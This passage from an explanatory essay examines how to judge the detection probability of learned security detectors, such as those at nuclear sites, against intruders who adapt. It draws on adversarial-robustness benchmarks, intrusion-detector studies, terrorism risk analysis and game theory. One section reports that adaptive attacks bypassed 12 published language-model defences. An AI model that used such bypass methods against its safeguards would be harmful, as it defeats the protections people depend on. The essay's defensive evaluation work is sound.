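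| 4 | 99.7% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 97.3% | 0.05% |

Quadrupling the noise lowers the classifier's score by about two and a half points. Over the same range, the share of pictures on which it withstands a deliberate search falls from about a third to almost none. A tester who saw only the first result might reasonably conclude that the classifier was robust.

### Defences and the attackers who adapt to them

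A model's score under chosen changes also depends on how well the attack searches for them. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 pictures, 46 of which a model classifies correctly before any attack. It still classifies 29 correctly after a simple attack, 27 after a stronger one, and 26 when another is added, so the same model's score under attack drops from 58% to 52%. The developers of another model on the list originally reported 58% on the full test, but it scores 53% under the standard set of attacks in *RobustBench*.

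Much larger drops occur when a defence works mainly by hindering the search for inputs that fool the model. Many attack programs rely on the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each number in the input. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing many of the model's mistakes. A standard attack then finds few of those mistakes, and the defence looks strong until somebody designs an adaptive attack, one made for that particular defence.

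Athalye and colleagues described this in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues is a standard reference on the need for adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite both in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and say that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break image-classifier defences published at top conferences. They also used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences of language models, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. They tested whether an attacker could beat each defence at all, not how hard it would be, so their figures don't show how the defences would do against someone with little time or skill.

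Nasr and colleagues put part of the blame on tests that reuse a fixed collection of old attacks. Each of those attacks once defeated an earlier system, but none was designed to defeat the new defence. If 100 old attacks all fail, and they are a random sample of their kind, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such attacks would succeed. That bound doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and an attacker who has studied the new defence will probably use one of those.

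The test can even be weaker than a random trial, because developers can also get the old attacks and may have trained or adjusted the defence on them. A filter that only memorised the 100 attacks would get a perfect score but stop no other attacks.

The library of defeat methods that the IAEA recommends for nuclear sites could mislead in the same way when a learned detector replaces an older sensor. Retrying the old methods is a sensible way to check that the new detector is no worse against them, but it reveals little about methods that work only on the new detector. This is presumably one reason the IAEA wants sites to revise the library when equipment changes.

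Croce and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are by definition not standardised, so two teams may get different scores for the same defence. *RobustBench* instead runs one set of attacks on every model and generally excludes three types of defence that tend to hinder those attacks, including any that use randomness. If an outsider finds a better attack on a listed model, the model's score goes down. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test is mostly accurate under these restrictions. That may well be true for the models they admit, but a site can't assume it about a detector that nobody has screened this way.

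### Attacks that the detector never trained on

The closest thing to a security sensor in this kind of research is probably the learned detector that monitors an industrial plant's computer network for signs of tampering with the control system. Published detection rates are often above 99%. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, suspected that these rates were high because the detectors were trained on the same types of attack they were tested on.

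The study used 274,628 network packets from a gas pipeline control system. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories. The study tested three published detectors, each built on a different learning method: a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes; and a neural network.

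In the ordinary test, each detector trained on about 80% of the packets and classified the rest, so every type of attack appeared in both parts. Kus and colleagues then removed one category of attack from the training data and measured how many packets from that category the detector caught.

The random forest caught 97.8% of the packets in one category when it was trained on that category, but only 2.2% when it wasn't. Leaving another category out of training cut the neural network's detection rate for it from 90.3% to 6.3%. In three of the seven categories, every detector lost at least 45 percentage points. The losses were mostly smaller in three others. In the last category, the random forest and the neural network still caught nearly all packets, while the support vector machine caught 54%.

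Detectors therefore did not always struggle with a new kind of attack, but the attacks' names were a poor guide to when they would. Three types of attack in one category have the same description in the dataset. When Kus and colleagues left out one type at a time, the detectors still recognised two of the three but did much worse on the third.

Precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks, hardly changed in any of these tests, so an operator who judged a detector by its alarms would not have known that it was missing almost an entire category of attacks.

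The random forest generally did best on the attacks it could recognise without having trained on them, but the support vector machine beat it by at least 8 points in the three hardest categories. Kus and colleagues suggest that a detector that models known attacks very accurately may fit them too closely to recognise others. Three detectors and one dataset are too few to establish this. If it holds generally, it would be a problem for buyers, who tend to compare detectors by their scores on known attacks.

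They consider a random split reasonable when future inputs will resemble past ones, as in ordinary image classification. But they argue that security is different, because nobody can list every threat in advance and attackers keep changing their tools.

Nobody designed the omitted attacks in this experiment to get past the detectors, so the losses come from unfamiliarity alone, and a deliberate search might find gaps even in the categories where detection held up. The losses could be much smaller for a camera, because a person who rolls under a fence still looks something like a person who walks, while two categories of network attack may have almost nothing in common. Sandia's 2018 video classifier was trained on people who walked, ran or rolled, so an equivalent experiment would leave the rollers out of training and then test how many of them the classifier caught.

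### Four tries without an adversary

Part of the gap between a headline score and dependable performance exists even without an attacker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that people find easy, some of them about pictures. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to succeed on all four tries within a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest scored 80.5%. When one success in four was enough, all five scored 100%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the all-four and one-in-four scores ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

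For the best models, most of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, succeeds four times in a row with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

So an average of 85.8% suggests that a 3% error rate is spread over enough families to affect about one in seven. It is not a sign of any special weakness to rewording.

Whether the strict or the lenient score is the better comparison for a sensor depends on whether the sensor or the intruder gets the extra tries. A camera may see an intruder in many frames, and if the frames differ enough, it needs to raise the alarm on only one of them, which resembles the lenient score. An intruder who can choose among four ways of crossing, and knows which ones the detector misses, needs only one that works. The strict score fits this case because it is the share of cases in which the detector catches all four.

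Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because failing them would be surprising, so the results don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. They may still matter for cameras, because mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

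Some researchers think that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure, at least when nobody is choosing the inputs. Mangal and colleagues argued in 2019 that requiring a network to be right about every input near a given one is too strong, and too expensive to verify. The network may fail only on inputs that the real world almost never produces. They proposed to draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the real-world distribution and, whenever the two are no more than a set distance apart, to require

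Pr(|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ k × |x′ − x|) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here f is the network's output, k limits how fast the output may change, and ε is the share of failures the user will tolerate. The standard requires similar inputs to nearly always give similar outputs. Researchers call standards of this type probabilistic robustness.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, developed a way to train models to a related standard. They make many random changes to a picture, within a size limit, and count the model as robust on that picture if it stays right for at least a share 1 − ρ of them. With ρ at 0.01, it has to withstand 99% of the changes. They compared their method with ordinary training and with several methods that train on chosen changes. On CIFAR-10, the scores for ordinary training, for the method that resisted chosen changes best, and for their own were:

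| Training | Unchanged pictures | Random changes, on average | Pictures that withstand 99% of random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| On chosen changes | 84.8% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their model is clearly the best of the three by the probabilistic standard, and it loses almost no accuracy on unchanged pictures. It would be the obvious choice for a camera that has to cope with rain and electronic noise. But when an adversary chooses the changes, it fails more than 99% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model.

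Robey and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain the contrast. It covers a model that draws a flat boundary between two classes of data, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. As the number of dimensions grows, the loss of ordinary accuracy shrinks towards zero if the model is allowed to fail on a fixed share of random changes, however small, but it doesn't shrink if the model must not fail on any.

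The reason is again that random changes to a picture run almost parallel to the boundary. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the boundary is flat, and random changes are spread evenly over all those up to some maximum length. The model withstands 99% of them if the boundary is at least about 4% of that maximum length away. An adversary could defeat it with a change only slightly longer than the distance to the boundary. Meeting the probabilistic standard requires so little sacrifice because it hardly restricts the model in the direction an adversary would pick.

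The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the task. In these experiments, the method that best resisted chosen changes lost nearly 10 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, the most resistant method lost about 8 points, but another that was nearly as resistant lost only about half a point. On handwritten digits, one method that trains on chosen changes lost 0.2 points and scored 94% under chosen changes, compared with 26% for the probabilistic method. The loss on CIFAR-10 has since shrunk. The 2024 model at the top of the *RobustBench* list gets 93.7% of unchanged pictures right, about one point below the ordinary model, although it is a much larger network. The "too strict" objection is therefore weaker now than it was in 2019, at least for small changes to small pictures.

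Checking a detector's worst case is harder than sampling its average performance. Robey and colleagues also show that, for some problems, learning to perform well in the worst case takes far more training examples than learning to perform well on average. This extra effort seems wasteful when no adversary chooses the inputs.

Newer work drops the assumption that the tester knows how the random changes are distributed. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, for example, Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution. They present this search as a complement to worst-case testing, useful for sensor noise of an unknown kind and perhaps for unsophisticated attackers who try changes at random.

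That search probably missed some bad distributions, so its result probably overstates the model's worst-case accuracy. In theory, letting the changes depend on the picture can only lower that accuracy or leave it unchanged. But in one experiment, the model was right 73% of the time under the worst distribution found that ignored the picture, and 84% of the time under the worst one found that depended on it.

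A probabilistic standard offers some protection against an intruder who acts blindly. If the detector withstands 99% of random changes to the scene, an intruder who gets one try at a random change has a 1% chance of success. If he can practise on a copy of the detector, 300 random tries give him a 95% chance of finding a change that works, and he would probably need fewer if he used the detector's output to guide his search. Once he has found a change that he can reproduce at the fence, his chance of success there is no longer 1%.

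## Can the adversary's choice be given a probability?

If a site knew how often intruders would use each way of crossing, it could weight the sensor's detection probabilities by those shares, and the average would again be the chance of catching the next intruder. Take the invented sensor that detects three approaches with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, and averages 0.947 in the testers' mix. Suppose that one intruder in five knows about the third approach and uses it, while the others choose in the same proportions as the testers. The chance of detecting the next intruder is then

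0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.947 ≈ 0.84.

If half of all intruders know about the third approach, the figure is 0.67. Testing the sensor can't measure that share, so someone has to estimate it from other evidence. Around 2010, terrorism risk analysts debated whether anyone can make such an estimate.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The argument grew out of a bioterrorism assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers first developed for nuclear reactor accidents. The analyst breaks an accident into a chain of events, gives each event a probability and multiplies the probabilities. The department's version was a tree with 18 stages. Some of the events were decisions by terrorists, and the department gave these fixed probabilities from experts. A National Research Council committee objected in 2008, and an appendix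 to its report argues against using such probabilities for the decisions of an intelligent adversary.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the method. They use a common formula,

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and C is the loss if it succeeds. A sensor's detection probability affects the second factor. For Ezell and colleagues, P(A) measures an analyst's belief about what a terrorist might do, given the available intelligence. All probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and they see "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural hazards.

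They accept that terrorists adapt, and would estimate the probabilities for the current defences, then estimate them again when the defences change. They concede that it is almost impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, so they would show decision makers the old and new estimates side by side.

Another argument for using probabilities is that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean much less. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Putting a number in the document would have helped by exposing that disagreement, but it wouldn't have shown whose estimate was right.

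### Estimates that change the attacker's plans

Brown and Cox, who had both served on the 2008 committee, object in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an attacker may act on information the defender doesn't have, or on the defender's own estimates.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The estimate is self-defeating, since the attacks the experts thought most likely now have probability zero. Revising the ranking doesn't help, because he will again choose the attack in the middle.

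An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know which attacks would work might try whichever one the defender's analysts rate as most likely to succeed. The analysts would then predict his choice just as well if they ranked the attacks at random.

Both attackers need to see the analysis, so secrecy would protect the estimates. It would not help in Brown and Cox's main example.

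### What the attacker can find out first

An attacker can carry out one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. Without defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the toll of either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so the death toll doesn't affect his choice.

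On these figures, the adversary should choose B. If he does, defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should protect only against B.

Now suppose that the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting now saves

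0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting is better by 36,000 lives, even though the defender's estimates for the two plans haven't changed. This is true only if the research can change which plan the attacker chooses. If it could only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, he would always choose B and the original advice would still hold.

This calculation still gives the attacker's choice a probability, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. So the example doesn't show that such probabilities are impossible, and Brown and Cox don't claim that it does. It shows that they depend on what the attacker can find out. A defender who agreed with Ezell and colleagues could try to estimate that too. If q is the chance that the attacker can research B, splitting is better when

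36,000 × q > 60,000 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above 0.625. But the defender may have no good reason to prefer a q of 0.4 to one of 0.8.

Brown and Cox would instead consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. They add a case in which the attacker can research both plans and uses A if both would work. He then uses A 30% of the time and B 42% of the time, and otherwise doesn't attack. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

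| What the attacker can research | Defend against B only | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting is the cautious choice, but it leads to 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker cannot research anything.

Brown and Cox also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he sometimes gives up. But by their own numbers, the risk is higher then than when he can't do any research. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time but succeeds whenever he does, while one who can't do any research always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time.

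### A sensor that the intruder can study

The attacker's research also changes the success rate of the attacks that take place. Before any research, plan B has a 60% chance of success. An attacker who has researched it drops the plan if it would fail, so every attack with B succeeds. The defender's estimate of 60% was good for the plan but too low for the attacks that take place.

The same selection makes an accurate test result irrelevant when an intruder can practise on an exact copy of a learned detector and crosses only if he has found a way past it. Practice is less useful if the copy differs from the detector on site. Suppose that the real detector always catches 95% of the ways of walking across a perimeter and always misses the rest, and that the copy gives the same result 90% of the time. If a randomly chosen way of walking gets past the copy, the chance that the real detector would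 catch it is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

If the same way also gets past a second copy whose errors are independent of the first copy's, the chance drops to about 0.19. A site can therefore raise the probability of detecting an intruder by making practice harder or less reliable, without changing the detector.

Brown and Cox make a similar point about patience. If the chance of success varies from day to day, an attacker can wait until he considers it good enough. A more patient attacker will succeed more often, so P(S | A) depends on a choice that doesn't appear in the formula.

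Records of real attacks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because they reflect who chose what in the past. Brown and Cox give an invented record of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either group. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only the totals would strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushed attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A sensor's log of real intrusions could be misleading in the same way if skilled intruders had favoured one approach.

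Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is right, but Ezell's point about scale is fair. A defender can work through every case by hand when there are two plans, but not when there are thousands.

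They also doubt that experts' forecasts are accurate enough to use. They quote an evaluation of a military system for predicting political crises, whose target was 80% accuracy. A naive model that relied largely on recent history came close to that target, but a model that only repeats the past misses every new outbreak of conflict. There may be no record for scoring forecasts of how an intruder will choose to cross a particular fence.

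### The advice to the US nuclear weapons complex

Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which protects US nuclear weapons and material, to ask whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could improve its security. In response, the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security "at this time", mainly because nobody had a comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies an adversary might use, or their probabilities of success.

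That objection applies to more than P(A). Without a complete list of strategies, the probabilities may not cover everything an adversary might do, and without success probabilities, the analyst also lacks P(S | A). Both problems apply to a learned detector when nobody can list the inputs it misses.

The committee still wanted the agency to use some of the techniques associated with PRA, particularly to study the security system itself and the uncertainties in its parts. It also recommended using creative methods to invent attack scenarios, considering a wide range of adversary capabilities and tactics, and listing objectives partly from the adversary's point of view. It said sites should regularly track what information an adversary could obtain, and use it to judge the most likely ways of attacking. This reintroduces a judgement of likelihood, though a rough ranking requires much less than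 a probability for each attack. Tracking the information also addresses Brown and Cox's question of what the attacker can find out. For a learned detector, that information would presumably include copies of the model and its test reports.

Vulnerability assessments of nuclear plants assume that an attack occurs, so they don't need P(A), the probability of an attack. But within each tactic, the mix of versions that testers use still serves as a set of probabilities for the adversary's choice, even though nobody chose that mix as a forecast.

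### Modelling the attacker's decision

Another option is to calculate what the attacker would do. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) uses a defender-attacker-defender model. The defender invests in protection, the attacker then chooses the attack that best serves his aims, and the defender responds. Chance still affects whether the defender detects the attack and how much damage it does, so a detection probability keeps its usual role once the attack is chosen.

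In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. With the invented sensor, any average over the three approaches is higher than the 0.40 that a well-informed intruder faces. But the 0.40 figure can be too pessimistic if the intruder doesn't know which approach is weakest, and he may choose a different approach if he has aims besides avoiding detection, such as bringing heavy equipment.

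In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua use probability distributions to represent the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. They criticise standard game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least shares a common starting estimate of them. In adversarial risk analysis, a computer draws one set of aims and beliefs from the distributions, works out the attacker's best choice given that set, and repeats this thousands of times. The defender's probability for a particular attack is the share of draws in which the attacker chooses it.

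Their example, with invented figures, is whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The defender thinks that a threat would come from one class of attacker with probability 0.8 and from another with probability 0.2. In 10,000 draws, the first class tries to hijack a plane 84% of the time and the second 39% of the time, so the overall probability is

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.75.

On the defender's scale of 0 to 100, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. With the same inputs, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The estimate of 0.75 for that probability could be badly wrong without changing the decision, so a rough estimate is good enough here.

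The calculation can become circular, because the attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until the defender has no more information. They then use a distribution that favours no option, and test whether the recommendation depends on it.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared several methods by applying them to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly, especially because he adapts to the defences. Both adversarial risk analysis and models like Parnell's help by breaking that judgement into smaller parts.

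These methods only partly answer Brown and Cox. They can represent doubt about which of three known approaches an intruder will prefer, but somebody has to list the approaches first. An intruder who has practised on a copy of a learned detector may have found an input that isn't on the list.

### Separating chance from ignorance

A defender can also decline to put a single probability on the adversary's choice. Darby explains the idea with a coin in *Evaluating Risk from Acts of Terrorism with Belief and Fuzzy Sets*, a 2006 Sandia paper. If the coin is fair, heads has a probability of one half, and the only uncertainty is chance. If the coin might be biased or have two heads, someone who knows nothing else about it can say only that the probability of heads lies between 0 and 1. More tosses can reduce that ignorance but not the randomness of a fair toss. Darby attributes most of the uncertainty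 about a terrorist's plans to ignorance, since the terrorist knows what he intends to do.

Darby represents ignorance using Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, which lets an analyst assign weight to a whole interval without dividing it among the values inside. In one example, the analyst puts a weight of 0.9 on an attack frequency between 0.001 and 0.01 a year, and 0.1 on a frequency between 0.0001 and 0.1. The analyst also assigns weights to intervals for the chance of success. Given an average of 4,000 deaths per successful attack, the expected loss is between 0.87 and 47.12 deaths a year. The top of that range is about 54 times the bottom. Most of the spread comes from the attack frequency, because the upper bound on its average is 21 times the lower bound, compared with 2.6 times for the chance of success.

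The same method gives the invented sensor a detection probability between 0.40 and 0.99 if the site knows nothing about the intruder's choice. Suppose intelligence supports, with a weight of 0.7, the view that he lacks the equipment for the third approach. The lower end then rises to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 ≈ 0.79. The site can use what it knows without making up a probability for the rest, though the range may be too wide to settle a decision.

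In *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations*, Darby, Berry and Brooks apply this distinction to the probability of interruption. They treat detection and delay times as matters of chance for a given set of adversary resources, but treat the resources themselves, including what the adversary knows about the security system, as a matter of ignorance.

That division works well for a sensor whose misses come from wind or electrical noise. But if a learned detector always misses the same inputs, its detection probability partly reflects ignorance of which inputs those are. A site that treats the whole probability as chance will underestimate an adversary who has studied the detector.

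More recent work on nuclear security has not settled the argument. In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022) argues that analysts can compute risk from a probability of attack, but that the result probably won't help them manage the risk. One reason, given in his earlier slides, is that the likelihood of an attack depends partly on the attacker's other opportunities and can change quickly. He would rank scenarios by how difficult they are for the adversary and how serious the consequences would be. In *Security Risk Management of Small Modular Reactors*, Cipiti, Wyss and colleagues measure difficulty by what an adversary would have to overcome to be reasonably sure of success. For a learned detector, that would have to include the work of finding an input the detector misses and reproducing that input on site.

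The American Nuclear Society's *Risk Informed Framework for Managing Nuclear Facility Security Risks* (2025) includes attack likelihood but separates it from how well the security system would perform in a given scenario. An operator who distrusts the likelihood estimate can still use the performance estimate.

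## What detection probability survives an adversary who makes the best choice?

A defender who can't predict the intruder's choice can still calculate a detection probability that holds whatever the intruder chooses. The method comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. The defender can often run the same sensor in more than one way, and by switching between them unpredictably, he may be able to guarantee a higher detection probability than he could by using only one.

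### Two settings and two approaches

Suppose a sensor has two settings, which raise equally many nuisance alarms, and an intruder has two ways to approach it. The detection probabilities, all invented, are:

| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Setting B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

An intruder who knows that the defender always uses A will choose approach 2, so A alone guarantees a detection probability of only 0.50. By the same reasoning, B alone guarantees 0.60.

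Now suppose that the defender picks the setting at random each night, using A with probability q. The intruder knows q but not which setting is on tonight. The sensor then detects approach 1 with probability

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.35q

and approach 2 with probability

0.50q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.90 − 0.40q.

Raising q increases the detection probability against approach 1 and lowers it against approach 2, so the guarantee is highest where the two probabilities are equal. At q = 0.4, both are 0.74, which is 14 percentage points above the guarantee from B alone, with no change to the sensor. A fixed rota that used A two nights in five wouldn't achieve this, because the intruder could learn the rota and pick his night.

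The intruder can also choose at random. If he uses approach 1 with probability r, setting A detects him with probability 0.50 + 0.45r and setting B with probability 0.90 − 0.30r. Both probabilities are again 0.74 when r is 8/15, or about 53%, so even a defender who knew r couldn't do better.

It is no coincidence that the two calculations agree. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do when there are two players, each has a finite number of options, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum. If the defender uses setting i with probability xᵢ, the intruder uses approach j with probability yⱼ, and pᵢⱼ is the detection probability for that pair, then

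max over x of (min over y of Σ xᵢ yⱼ pᵢⱼ) = min over y of (max over x of Σ xᵢ yⱼ pᵢⱼ).

This is the minimax theorem. The left side is the highest detection probability the defender can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest the intruder can force. Their common value, here 0.74, is called the value of the game.

### Where the average and the worst case meet

Statisticians call the intruder's best mix, 53% approach 1 and 47% approach 2, the least favourable distribution. Under any other mix, at least one of the two settings has an average detection probability above 0.74. For example, setting A would average 0.86 if 80% of intruders used approach 1, and setting B would average 0.84 if only 20% did.

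So 0.74 is the worst-case detection probability for a defender who mixes the settings optimally. It is also the average detection probability when testers draw their trials from the least favourable distribution. In this game, the average is misleading only if testers weight the trials differently from that distribution.

However, a good score on that test wouldn't prove that the defender runs the sensor well. Setting A alone also averages 0.74 under the least favourable distribution, and an intruder who knew that the defender always used A could cut the detection probability to 0.50. Testers would also have to try each approach separately against the defender's actual routine.

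### A game at a checkpoint

Heasler, Wood and Reichmuth (2007), in *Game Theoretic Evaluation of Threat Detection Problems*, a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, apply this reasoning to a checkpoint that screens containers. The adversary either sends nothing or sends a threat in one of N configurations. The detector produces a signal S, which may be one number or many, and the operator chooses an algorithm δ that uses S to decide whether to pass or detain the container. The expected loss from using δ against configuration j is

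R(δ, j) = ∫ L(δ(S), j) × f(S | j) dS,

where L is the loss from each decision, and f(S | j) is the distribution of signals that configuration j produces. The operator looks for the algorithm whose expected loss is smallest when the adversary responds with his most damaging mix.

When the game is scored by losses, false alarms count too, because detaining a harmless container also causes a loss. If the checkpoint can inspect only a small share of containers, Heasler and colleagues fix the false alarm rate at that share and solve the game under this limit.

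They find the least favourable distribution by having a computer play the game many times. In each round, the defender uses the best algorithm against the average of the adversary's earlier choices, and the adversary replies with the configuration that does the most damage. In the example with two settings, the defender chooses B while approach 1 makes up less than 53% of the adversary's past choices. The adversary replies with approach 1, so its share rises. Once it passes 53%, the defender switches to A, the adversary switches to approach 2, and the share falls again. Each new round changes the average less than the one before, so the swings shrink and the share settles at 53%.

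Heasler and colleagues take this to suggest that two intelligent opponents who study past results would arrive at the same solution. That is plausible for smugglers who face the same checkpoint for years, but less convincing for attacks on a nuclear site, where neither side gets much practice against the other.

They conclude that nobody can properly evaluate a detector without a game when an intelligent adversary controls the threat. If testers assume a weaker adversary and tune the detector for it, their result will be too optimistic. With the two settings, testers who used approach 1 in 80% of trials would choose A and report a detection probability of 0.86, but an intruder could then reduce that to 0.50.

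A red team can also underestimate what a sensor can do if the defender hasn't optimised how he uses it. Against a defender who always used A, it would report 0.50 for a sensor that can guarantee 0.74. The 0.50 would still be the right figure for that site until the defender changed his routine. Heasler and colleagues conclude that red teaming and tuning have to proceed together, and that the ideal red team would use the least favourable distribution.

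In a notional example, they compared the game's solution with a plain threshold, the usual rule when the signal is a single number. At false alarm rates up to about 5%, the threshold did worse than detaining containers at random. Detaining a random 5% of containers catches 5% of threats whatever the adversary does, but a threshold that detains 5% of harmless containers may catch less than 5% of threats, because the adversary chooses his configuration with the threshold in mind.

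This is a single example with a simple model of measurement noise, so it doesn't establish how often thresholds fail. When a missed threat was treated as vastly worse than a false alarm and the operator could inspect any number of containers, the game's solution was a plain threshold. But that threshold had a high false alarm rate, and operators usually need a low one. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give an example from computer security in which one event in 100,000 is an attack. Even if the detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in a thousand is real when the false alarm rate is 1%. They also want buyers to choose the detector that does best against the worst type of attack, rather than the one that does best on average.

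### Does the intruder want what the game assumes?

Heasler and colleagues defend the zero-sum assumption for terrorists, who would count any harm to the operator as their own gain. The entries in the loss table are still debatable. In one of their examples, the solution changed considerably when each threat caught was counted as a benefit to the operator instead of as zero.

With the two settings, the mixed routine detects either approach with probability 0.74, whatever the intruder's aims. His aims affect only whether the defender could do better. If the site knew that 80% of intruders needed approach 1 to bring in heavy equipment, always using A would detect 86% of all intruders, though the guaranteed detection probability would drop to 0.50. A site might also accept a lower detection probability for an approach that could do little damage.

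Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, consider the zero-sum assumption too pessimistic. In their game, the attacker earns a reward that depends on how he attacks, even if the defender catches him, and loses a fixed amount if caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also loses from false alarms, so the game isn't zero-sum. But the loss from false alarms depends only on the defender's choice, so it doesn't affect what the attacker should do, and they show that the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. The generality of this result is limited because they assume that the two sides' payoffs are opposite apart from false alarms.

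In their solution, the defender picks at random from a few rules, each of which raises an alarm when an attacker would gain more than some threshold from a behaviour. The attacker imitates only the kinds of normal behaviour that would gain him the most. The defender therefore needs to consider how much an attacker would gain from a behaviour, as well as how unusual it is. The assumption that a caught attacker keeps his reward suits one of the paper's examples, malicious apps that make money before the app store removes them. It suits theft of nuclear material less well, because guards who catch the thief in time also recover the material.

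When payoffs are not opposed, the standard solution can overstate how well the defender does. In many security games, the defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it and picks the best target. This is called a Stackelberg game. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is that he picks the one the defender would prefer. Suppose two targets tie for the attacker, but an attack on one would cause the defender a loss of 2 and an attack on the other a loss of 10. Under the convention, the defender loses 2, but if the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, the defender loses 6 on average.

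Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, proved a general formula for this overstatement. They also tested an alternative in which the defender plans for an attacker who usually picks better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. In simulated computer networks with decoys, it beat the standard solution in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, raising the defender's payoff by 46% to 175%. The simulated attackers followed formulas, so the results don't show how people would behave.

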